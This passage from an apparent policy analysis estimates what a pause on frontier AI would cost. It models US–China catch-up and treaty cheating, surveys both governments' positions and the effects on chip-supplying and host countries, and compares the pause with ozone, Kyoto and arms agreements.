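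$$T=\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

where $G$ is the gap when the leader stops, $a$ is the distance the trailing state covers each month by its own research, and $\delta$ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning.

In an illustrative case, a trailing state is six months and 100 points behind the leader, and has been advancing about 16.7 points a month. If 80% of that progress comes from learning from the leader, its own research supplies only 3.3 points a month. Once the leader halts, the trailing state slows down as it runs out of things to learn, advancing 10 points a month when half the gap remains and 3.3 at the end. It needs 12 months to catch up, twice the original lag. A rival that started at the same pace but relied entirely on its own research would need only six.

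In Gan's full model, where better AI also speeds up research, learning provides 81% of the trailing state's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share. Gan calculates how much learning would make a six-month lag consistent with a 12-month catch-up time, both of which are judgments by the AI Futures Project. In the simpler version of the model, a four-month lag with the same catch-up time would imply 94%, and an eight-month lag 58%. The six-month lag is close to Epoch AI's estimates, but the 12-month catch-up time has no such support.

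If both states halt, the gap between them stays the same, but the longer the halt lasts, the faster the trailing state could close it by cheating. In the model, installed compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. After two years, compute has grown 16-fold and the trailing state's own research could run four times as fast. In the example above, its research would add 13.3 points a month instead of 3.3, and the catch-up time would drop from 12 months to about five. The full model gives a catch-up time of 8.6 months after one year of compliance and 5.7 after two.

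The leader therefore has less and less time to discover a secret programme and restart its own. Gan uses a simple game to test when this would end an agreement. Each state gets 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 1.0 from an open race, and 3.2 from a secret advance that nobody answers in time. A state that inspectors catch cheating in time gets 1.0, as in an open race. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, since cheating is then worth 2.5 on average, no more than complying. This gives limited protection, because 68% of any secret programmes that states did start would still succeed.

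As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep the same chance of catching a cheat in time. Neither state will accept inspections that burden it by more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race.

| Months into the pause | Time the trailing state needs to catch up | Cost of inspections as a share of each state's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 57% |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 67% |
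| 12 | 8.6 months | 80% |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 97% |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 120% |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, while Plan A's pause would last five years by Gan's account. If inspections cost half as much, the 19-month limit rises to about 32 months, and if they cost twice as much, no agreement can start. Committing both states to the same safety research, and checking that they do it, extends the limit to 25.5 months because it makes cooperation more valuable. A rival six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, which rules out an agreement at the assumed cost of inspections.

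The model supports part of the case for the US getting further ahead first. Halving the rate at which the trailing state learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months. But a stronger leader can make its rival less willing to comply. If the leader expected to have 55% of the control over AI after an open race, instead of 50%, the limit would fall from 19 months to 11. At 60%, it would fall to three months, because the trailing state would gain so little from the agreement that it would be more tempted to cheat.

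The compute assumption conflicts with the economic estimates. Plan A is cheaper partly because companies keep building data centres, but those would also give a cheat more compute. With compute doubling every three months, the limit falls to 11 months. MIRI's tighter chip controls would lengthen that limit but cost industry more.

All these dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration. Gan concedes that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and on control of AI, and also treats being overtaken, even briefly, as a serious defeat. In the full model, a rival that cheated from the first day of a three-year pause would pass the waiting leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. These dates therefore matter only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, such as for a cyberattack.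 If nuclear deterrence holds as well as Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect, a lead of a few months may not be worth much.

The same result suggests that a trailing state would give up little chance of winning. Learning can help it catch up with the leader but not overtake it. At the same capability and with equal time to build up compute, its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. But that figure comes from the same assumed inputs, and Chinese companies evidently think they can do better.

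A joint pause is better for the leader than pausing alone mainly because the leader keeps its lead. In the model, racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the risk to 29%, and a joint pause lowers it to 27%, but pausing alone uses up the leader's entire lead. These figures assume that the danger from both states ends once one of them has built the most advanced AI the model considers. If the trailing state's development stays dangerous after that, a pause by the leader alone leaves the risk at 94%.

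### What Washington and Beijing say

Trump called the push for slower AI development a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment (Hsiao 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). These claims can't both be right about relative power, because a slowdown can't both strengthen and weaken China against the US.

Part of the explanation is that Amodei proposed more than a slowdown. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, and both would hurt China whatever the US did about its own models. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), an article from Russian state media, reports what experts told the Chinese newspaper Global Times. One of them, Ma Jihua, thought that no company would slow down and that each simply wanted the others to. Such comments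 show distrust of American motives, but not how much Beijing thinks it would lose from a pause that applied equally to both countries.

The distrust is older than Amodei's essay. When the two governments met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and soon turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser in 2024, told the newspaper that China naturally sees American proposals for limits as a trap.

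American officials talk mostly about keeping the US lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the US couldn't have a moratorium without losing its edge to China. Trump said he wanted to keep the country ahead, but he also dismissed the danger as "a hoax" and said robots weren't going to take over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. People who see no danger would refuse restraint even if they expected to lose very little by it, so Trump's refusal isn't good evidence that he expects a large loss.

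Both governments also have reason to exaggerate their losses. A state that appears reluctant can ask for more in return. China could ask for looser export controls, for example, and the US for stricter inspections. Admitting that it would lose little would weaken a state's position in any later negotiation.

So far the United States and China have agreed only on steps that require them to give up almost nothing. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi decided to start a dialogue on AI, which China's foreign ministry confirmed (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). In September the two countries added a channel for reporting AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November, before a third summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to share methods for testing advanced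 models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

After the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the vaguer Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes from Xinhua, Xi called for AI to "remain under human control". On the same day, Trump told other leaders at the summit that the US would oppose anything that might "control or stifle" AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

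None of these steps would slow any training run. According to VOA, McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. The talks could still lower the cost of inspections under a later agreement if each side learned from them how the other tests and monitors its models. In Gan's game, that cost largely determines how long an agreement lasts.

### What the two governments do

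Spending by governments and companies is better evidence than their statements, though it has to be read carefully. The AI Index puts private AI investment in the US at $285.9 billion, as Caixin Global reports. This shows that investors expect large profits, but not how much the US government values a lead. Comparing private investment in the US and China would also leave out Chinese state funding.

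American export policy is more revealing, because it costs American companies sales. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from using them in data centres there. US-based companies are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Yet Trump suggested the same week that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones exist (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). He seems willing to give up some trade for a lead of a few years, but not to deny China good chips indefinitely.

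China's official policy puts more weight on adoption. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council set targets of more than 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Xi has also promoted open-source AI abroad. A pause would affect almost none of this. If Beijing cared only about adoption, it would lose little by accepting restraint and would even benefit from an American halt.

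But Chinese companies are still trying hard to reach the frontier. Z.ai released two major models between June and August 2026, and DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei chips to depend less on Nvidia. Switching chips would also help with adoption, so by itself it is weak evidence of a push for the frontier. Together with Beijing's objections to export controls, it suggests that China values the chance to catch up, though nobody outside the government can say how much.

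### Countries that use, host or supply AI

Most countries have no company that could build a frontier model, so they have no lead to lose in a pause. They would keep existing models but lose access to the better ones that would have come later, along with some of the growth those would have brought. The best open models are only about four months behind the frontier, so people in these countries could soon download models nearly as good as the best ones built before the pause. A long cap could also stop these countries from ever developing frontier AI of their own.

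These countries bear part of the risk now without deciding how fast anyone develops AI, and they would share the benefit if restraint prevented a catastrophe. But their governments don't necessarily want a halt. According to Hsiao, European governments answered Amodei's proposal by saying that stopping AI wasn't an option. Xi has warned developing countries that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" and offered to help them build up their own AI, which a strict treaty would make harder. Signatories might have to offer such countries something in return, as rich countries paid poorer ones under the ozone treaty.

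Restrictions have already had a small effect on countries that host data centres. After the US tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms, data centres in parts of Asia had more computing capacity than they could use, Tom's Hardware notes, citing Bloomberg. An agreement that cut training everywhere could leave far more capacity idle, although owners could use some of the spare chips to run existing models for local customers.

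Economies that supply AI chips could lose the most relative to their size. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory used with them. As an illustration, if AI hardware made up 10% of a small economy's output and a treaty halved orders, output would fall by 5% until workers and factories switched to other work. By comparison, Capital Economics expects the US to lose 0.3 points of growth in a pullback. McCluskey projects a steep fall in chipmakers' shares, which hints at the danger, but his model doesn't estimate national output.

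The terms matter more to these two countries than to almost anyone else. They might lose little under Plan A, but they might lose most of their orders for training chips under MIRI's draft. Taiwan might also become less secure. Some people there believe that other countries are more likely to defend the island because they need its chips, and a long halt in data-centre construction would weaken that incentive. But a less intense contest between the US and China could make Taiwan safer, so it is unclear whether Taiwan would be more or less secure overall.

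The table assumes a pause that inspectors can verify and that applies to every developer.

| Type of state | What it loses | What it keeps | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state (the US) | The chance to extend its lead, and profits and growth from newer models | Its present lead, existing models and their further adoption | Many growth estimates that disagree widely; no accepted value for the lead |
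| Trailing state (China) | The chance to overtake, and new foreign models to learn from | Adoption, open models and protection from a widening gap | Good on the size of the gap in months; little beyond official statements and assumed values on what overtaking is worth |
| Chip suppliers (Taiwan, South Korea) | Orders for training chips, mainly if the agreement limits compute | Orders for running existing models, and for other electronics | Weak: one share-price model, which doesn't cover national output |
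| Data-centre hosts (Malaysia, Singapore) | Rent and construction work | Spare capacity for other customers | Weak: reports of idle capacity after US export rules |
| Other users of AI | Later access to better models, and perhaps the chance to build their own | Existing models, including nearly equal open ones | Very weak: reasoning from the growth estimates for rich countries |

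## How the estimates compare with past costs of ozone, climate and arms agreements

Governments have had to act on disputed cost estimates before. In the late 1980s, US officials expected a treaty protecting the ozone layer to cost the country about $21 billion, and the Senate approved it unanimously. A decade later, one government office put the yearly cost of the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, at $7 billion and another put it at $397 billion. The US never ratified it. Under arms agreements, states gave up military strength but often saved money.

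### Ozone

Companies once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. In the upper atmosphere these chemicals release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to halve their CFC use by 1998, and later to stop it altogether.

*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimates, made at the time, for the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1985 dollars, the agency expected the treaty to cost the US $21 billion and bring $3,575 billion in benefits by preventing skin cancer and cataracts. The cost was about 0.5% of one year's US output, spread over decades. The agency estimated that the US would have gained $1,373 billion in benefits at the same cost even if no other country had acted.

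The estimated benefits depend heavily on the period covered. EPA counted through 2165 and expected the treaty to prevent more than five million American deaths. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore 1987), a memo from the president's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), counted only people alive then or born by 2075. It estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths, and that a further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700. Sunstein also gives a rough worldwide estimate that stops in 2060. It includes only 333,500 avoided deaths, valued at about $1 million each, but the total benefits are still nearly five times the $235 billion cost. Signing could therefore have been the right decision even if American officials had greatly overestimated the benefits.

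The Reagan administration used these estimates when deciding on ozone controls. According to Sunstein, a study by the Council of Economic Advisers helped settle a dispute between the EPA and the White House budget office, which opposed strict controls. *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (DeCanio 2003) also concludes that economic arguments played a significant role in the decision. Governments have no comparable calculation for AI, because the benefit of restraint depends on a risk whose probability forecasters put anywhere from almost zero to more than 50%.

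The ozone treaty cost the US little, partly because the country had already made some of the cuts. In 1978 EPA banned CFCs in most spray cans, and American production of cans that used them fell by nearly 95%. When US negotiators first called for international controls in 1983, they were asking other countries to do the same. In the first section's terms, the 1978 reduction is part of the path without a treaty, so it isn't part of the treaty's cost.

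Companies could also replace CFCs, since a refrigerator can cool food just as well with a different fluid. DuPont, the world's largest producer, was making progress on substitutes by 1986 and could expect a worldwide market for them if other countries signed. Britain resisted longer, largely because Imperial Chemical Industries exported CFCs, until that company also saw a business opportunity in substitutes. AI developers would have no full substitute for a more capable general model under a cap on capability, because the agreement would forbid any other model that was equally capable. Specialised models could replace part of what is lost, for example in drug design.

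Some forecasts were much higher. *The High Cost of Cool*, a study by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, put the cost of ending CFC production by 1996 at $44.5 to $99.4 billion over ten years for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone. That is more than the EPA's total, though it was for a complete ban rather than a 50% cut. Even the highest figure averaged only about 0.14% of US output a year.

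American action alone would have helped for only a few decades. Officials expected the ozone layer to shrink by 15.7% by 2050 without controls, 10.4% if only the US acted and 1.9% under the treaty. For 2100, they expected losses of 50%, 49% and 1.2%. Acting alone would have made little difference by then because developing countries would have been using far more CFCs, so the US had a reason to help pay for those countries to join.

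### How the Multilateral Fund paid poorer states

Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987, but more of their people were starting to buy refrigerators. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had caused over 90% of the problem. The treaty let developing countries increase their CFC use up to a limit for ten years, then gave them ten more years to halve it. It also provided for trade sanctions against countries that didn't comply.

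Richer countries agreed to cover the costs through the Multilateral Fund, which started with $400 million, according to Sunstein. The Fund pays incremental costs, meaning the extra expense of doing without the banned chemicals. If a refrigerator factory needed $3 million of new equipment but would save $1 million on materials, the Fund would pay $2 million. A committee with equal numbers of members from developed and developing countries approves the projects.

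The Fund could work this way because engineers can price a machine. Under an AI agreement, the owner of an idle data centre could submit a similar claim, and so could a chipmaker with cancelled orders. A country that had hoped for faster growth from AI could not submit one, because nobody could check how fast it would have grown. The sums would also be much larger. The Fund spent roughly $4 billion in its first three decades, which would compensate a country with a $400 billion economy, about the size of Malaysia's, for losing 1% of its output for one year.

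### Why two Kyoto estimates differed by a factor of 57

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 would have required the US to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7% below their 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. Sunstein relies on the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who put the total cost to the US at $325 billion. That is about 15 times EPA's figure for the ozone treaty, or about 3% of one year's US output. The $325 billion estimate assumes that rich countries could trade emissions permits, so a country where cuts are expensive could pay for cheaper cuts in another rich country. The estimate fell to $91 billion with worldwide trading and rose to $852 billion with no trading.

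Influential analyses concluded that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the US far more than it gained, the reverse of the ozone treaty. Developing countries had accepted no limits, and many other countries had accepted targets that cost them little. Russia agreed to stay at its 1990 emissions level when its emissions had already fallen to 70% of that, and Germany promised an 8% cut when it had already achieved 10%. Sunstein says he aims to explain how American officials saw the treaty, and he doesn't endorse any of the figures.

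Officials in Washington could choose between very different estimates of the Kyoto Protocol's cost. The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) put it at $7 to $12 billion a year, about 0.1% of GDP, in the White House's *The Kyoto Protocol and the President's Policies to Address Climate Change* (1998). The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's independent statistics office, estimated $13 to $397 billion for 2010, or 0.1% to 4.2% of GDP, in *Impacts of the Kyoto Protocol on U.S. Energy Markets and Economic Activity*.

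*Climate Change* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, later explained most of the difference between the estimates. Its figures, in 1992 dollars, lead from the lowest estimate to the highest in three steps.

| Estimate of the loss in 2010 | Amount | Why it is higher than the one above |
|---|---|---|
| CEA, with wide international trading | $7 billion | |
| CEA, with no trading | $54–60 billion | The US makes every cut at home |
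| EIA, with no trading, lost productive capacity only | $72 billion | Faster economic growth, and other differences between the models |
| EIA, with no trading, including adjustment costs | $397 billion | Workers and equipment stand idle while the economy adapts to dearer energy |

Trading accounts for a factor of about eight and adjustment costs for a factor of 5.5. Everything else adds only about a quarter, partly because the CEA assumed growth of 2.1% a year and the EIA 2.3%, and a larger economy would have produced more emissions to cut.

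EIA's published range of $13 billion to $397 billion is misleading because its two ends measure different things. The low end counts only lost capacity under the loosest target, while the high end also includes adjustment costs, under the strictest target. With adjustment costs included, the estimate for the loosest target is $96 billion, so the strictest target costs about four times as much, rather than 30 times.

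In *Comparing Cost Estimates for the Kyoto Protocol*, EIA set its results beside those of other modelling teams, all assuming no trading. Five teams put the loss of productive capacity in 2010 at between $60 billion and $94 billion. Estimates of the total loss varied more widely, from 1.0% to 4.2% of GDP, mostly because the teams disagreed about how much a sudden rise in energy prices would disrupt the economy. EIA expected most of that disruption to pass. In its strictest case, the loss fell from 4.2% of GDP in 2010 to 0.8% in 2020.

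Estimates for an AI pause can also differ depending on whether they count the temporary disruption from an abrupt halt to data-centre construction. The EIA notes that modelled costs are lower when people have more time to prepare. An AI treaty that gave companies two years' notice would probably disrupt the economy less than one that took effect immediately, though companies might use those two years to train as much as they could.

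Politicians picked the estimates that suited them. In 2002, the chairman of the White House Council on Environmental Quality testified that Kyoto would have cost "up to $400 billion" in 2010, the highest of the EIA's six results. The CEA's lowest figures relied on permits from developing countries that hadn't yet agreed to take part. Neither extreme matched the signed treaty, which allowed trading among rich countries. For that case, the CEA's method gave $23 to $26 billion, or about 0.24% of GDP.

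### Why the size of the cut matters so much

The cost of lost capacity is roughly the area of a triangle. The first tonne of carbon costs almost nothing to avoid, and the last one costs the full permit price, so the average is about half the price:

$$\text{loss}\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,q$$

Here $p$ is the price per tonne and $q$ is the number of tonnes avoided. Without a treaty, EIA expected US carbon emissions to reach 1,790 million tonnes in 2010, and the strictest target was about 1,252 million. At a price of $348 a tonne, the formula gives

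$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 348\times 538\text{ million}\approx \$94\text{ billion}$$

which is the top of EIA's own range for lost capacity in 1996 dollars. If the price rises in step with the size of the cut, half the cut costs only a quarter as much. IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the UN's climate science panel, notes this squared relationship in EIA's results. It also reports that the loss in one scenario fell from 0.64% to 0.3% of GDP once the modellers counted the benefit of returning the permit revenue to taxpayers.

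EIA predicted that US emissions from energy in 2010 would be 33% above the 1990 level, but they were only about 11% above it, partly because of the recession. The strictest target would therefore have required a cut of about 16% instead of 30%.

The Brookings paper *Estimates of the Costs of Kyoto-Marrakesh Versus the McKibbin-Wilcoxen Blueprint* treats this sensitivity to unexpected economic change as the treaty's core flaw. A fixed ceiling on training compute would have the same problem, because its cost depends on how fast AI would have advanced without it. The squared relationship is less likely to hold for AI. Companies that must cut emissions start with the tonnes that are cheapest to cut, but a ban on new frontier models could remove some of the most valuable uses of AI along with the least valuable. Amodei's pacing might still cost proportionally little if companies used a short wait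 to do work they would otherwise have done later.

The same Brookings paper cites estimates that the price of permits fell by 14% to 85% after a large buyer withdrew from the treaty and the rules on forests became more generous. The buyer's withdrawal made compliance cheaper for the remaining countries. Withdrawal from an AI agreement would probably have the opposite effect, because a major developer that left would increase the military risk for everyone still complying.

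More recent climate estimates cover the whole world and a longer period. According to the IPCC's 2022 report on mitigation, limiting warming to 2°C would reduce world GDP in 2050 by 1.3% to 2.7% compared with existing policies. Limiting it to 1.5°C would reduce GDP by 2.6% to 4.2%. These figures leave out the climate damage avoided, much as the growth estimates for AI leave out any catastrophe avoided.

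### How past forecasts turned out

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared forecasts of total cost with later measurements for more than two dozen environmental and workplace safety rules, and found that the forecasts tended to be too high.

Some of these rules seemed cheap because they did less than officials expected. In the journal version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) found that forecasters often misjudged how much pollution a rule would remove, because they had the starting point wrong or because companies didn't fully comply. Suppose officials expect 100 factories to install a $1 million filter. If 20 already have one and 10 ignore the rule, the benefits are smaller than expected and the total cost is $70 million instead of $100 million, even though officials forecast the price of a filter correctly.

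In other cases, reducing pollution became cheaper because companies invented better methods. This happened especially under policies such as tradable permits, which let companies profit from finding cheaper solutions.

Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, tested forecasts of the cost of limiting CFCs, the best-known example of overestimated costs. When a government limits how much of a chemical companies can sell, the price rises until the last buyer finds it cheaper to do without, so the price increase measures the cost of the last unit of reduction. Hammitt compared this increase with forecasts published shortly before and after the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The earlier forecasts were well above the actual cost for CFC-11 and CFC-12, two of the most common CFCs, but not for CFC-113, a solvent.

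The evidence is also limited. A later review, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), covers 13 EPA rules. All are American rules that required companies to spend money on compliance, and the rules researchers chose to study may not be typical.

Estimates for AI could also turn out too high, because errors about the baseline could easily recur. If AI progress slowed on its own, as US emissions growth did, an agreement would cost less than today's forecasts imply. Cheating would also lower the cost, but it would leave more of the danger in place. New methods would reduce the cost less than they did with CFCs, because MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A would both hold back research on better algorithms.

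The cost of AI restraint is forgone gains, so nobody could measure it afterwards the way Hammitt measured the price of CFCs. After a ten-year pause, economists would still disagree about how fast the economy would have grown without it. It is also harder to guess whether AI estimates are too high or too low. Companies that expect to pay for a rule have reason to exaggerate its cost, and AI companies have a similar reason to exaggerate what their future models will do. But Acemoglu's inputs describe AI systems from 2023 or earlier, and forecasters can't easily value products that nobody has invented, so estimates could also be too low. The record on pollution rules is therefore a weak reason to discount any particular AI estimate.

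### Arms agreements that saved money

In 1922, the US, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited their battleships and largely stopped them from building new ones for ten years. The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, had opened the negotiations by offering to scrap 15 large warships under construction, on which the US had already spent over $330 million, or nearly 0.5% of its yearly output. Keeping the ships would not have recovered that money, and finishing them would have cost more. US Navy spending fell from about $650 million in fiscal 1921 to about $330 million in 1923, a saving of roughly 0.4% of GDP a year. Some of that decline would have followed the end of the First World War anyway.

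The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required states to give up military strength. The US gave up the chance to outbuild every other navy, and it promised not to strengthen its bases in Guam and the Philippines. Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the US could each have, but withdrew from the treaty in the 1930s. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies competed to build more of them. The US also finished two of its cancelled warships as aircraft carriers. A cap on frontier AI might similarly push states to compete in drones and small specialised models.

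President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in November 1969 without asking any other country to do the same. The US kept its defensive research and destroyed its stockpile. Its whole chemical and biological programme cost a few hundred million dollars a year in an economy of about $1 trillion, so ending the biological weapons work saved well under 0.1% of GDP. The US also gave up little military strength, because nuclear weapons already deterred attacks and commanders had little use for germs whose effects they couldn't control.

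The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built a huge programme. The deception did the US little lasting military harm, partly because American security had never depended on matching those weapons. If AI can bring the decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner expects, a secret AI programme would be far more dangerous to a state that had stopped its own.

New START, a treaty between the US and Russia that expired in February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. In 2020, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the treaty's lapse would cost the US nothing if the country kept to its existing plans. Putting more warheads on existing missiles would be fairly cheap. Buying enough missiles, submarines and bombers to return to the much larger forces of the early 1990s could cost over $400 billion over several decades,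 a total equal to about 2% of one year's economic output. How much the treaty saved therefore depended on what the US would have built without it.

A government that gives up battleships or warheads loses no civilian output and can spend the money on something else. Restraint on AI would also save the cost of training new models, but most of that money would stay with private companies, which expected to earn more than they spent. The arms cases are therefore a better guide to narrow agreements on autonomous weapons or automated cyberattacks, where states would lose little civilian output, than to broad restraint on AI.

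### The costs side by side

The table converts all these estimates to shares of GDP and includes some of the AI estimates from earlier sections. Positive numbers are losses unless labeled as savings.

| Case | Share of GDP | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty, US (EPA) | 0.5% of one year's output | The whole cost over many decades |
| Kyoto, US (Nordhaus and Boyer) | About 3% of one year's output | The whole cost, with trading among rich countries |
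| Kyoto, US (CEA) | 0.07–0.11% | One year, 2010, with wide trading |
| Kyoto, US (EIA's strictest case) | 4.2%, then 0.8% | Single years, 2010 and 2020, with no trading |
| Limiting warming to 2°C, world (IPCC) | 1.3–2.7% | One year, 2050 |
| Limiting warming to 1.5°C, world (IPCC) | 2.6–4.2% | One year, 2050 |
| Naval limits of 1922, US | Saving of roughly 0.4% | Yearly navy spending, 1923 against 1921 |
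| Ending biological weapons, US | Saving of less than 0.1% | Yearly spending |
| New START, US (CBO) | Saving of zero to about 2% of one year's output | Weapons bought over several decades |
| No gains from AI at all, US (Acemoglu) | About 0.7% | Productivity after ten years |
| AI frozen at mid-2026 models, substantial scenario | 0.6–4.8% | One year, 2030 |
| AI frozen at mid-2026 models, extreme scenario | About 18% | One year, 2030 |
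| Ten years at 2% growth instead of 4.5% | 22% | The tenth year |
| Ten years at 2% growth instead of 15% | 70% | The tenth year |

Several of these numbers can't be compared directly. The ozone treaty's 0.5% is a one-time cost spread over decades, while a loss of 0.5% in one year could recur every year. Acemoglu's 0.7% is an upper limit, since restraint would leave existing models in use. Neither the savings in the arms cases nor the AI rows include the military strength that states give up.

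The estimates are also based on very different evidence. Engineers could price a new refrigerator factory, and power companies already knew the cost of burning gas instead of coal. Nobody has observed an economy in which AI does most of the work, so the estimates in the last rows depend on guesses about growth. Those estimates also assume that a halt would remove all the extra growth.

The IPCC's figures are the most useful comparison for a short pause, because in both cases the economy keeps growing but falls behind where it would have been. In the panel's scenarios, the world economy at least doubles between 2020 and 2050, which requires growth of about 2.3% a year. At that rate, a loss of 4.2% puts the world less than two years behind. If growth never caught up afterwards, the two-year pause in the first section would leave output 3.8% lower, near the top of the IPCC's range. Governments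 approved the summary of the 2022 report line by line, but most still haven't adopted policies strict enough to incur those costs.
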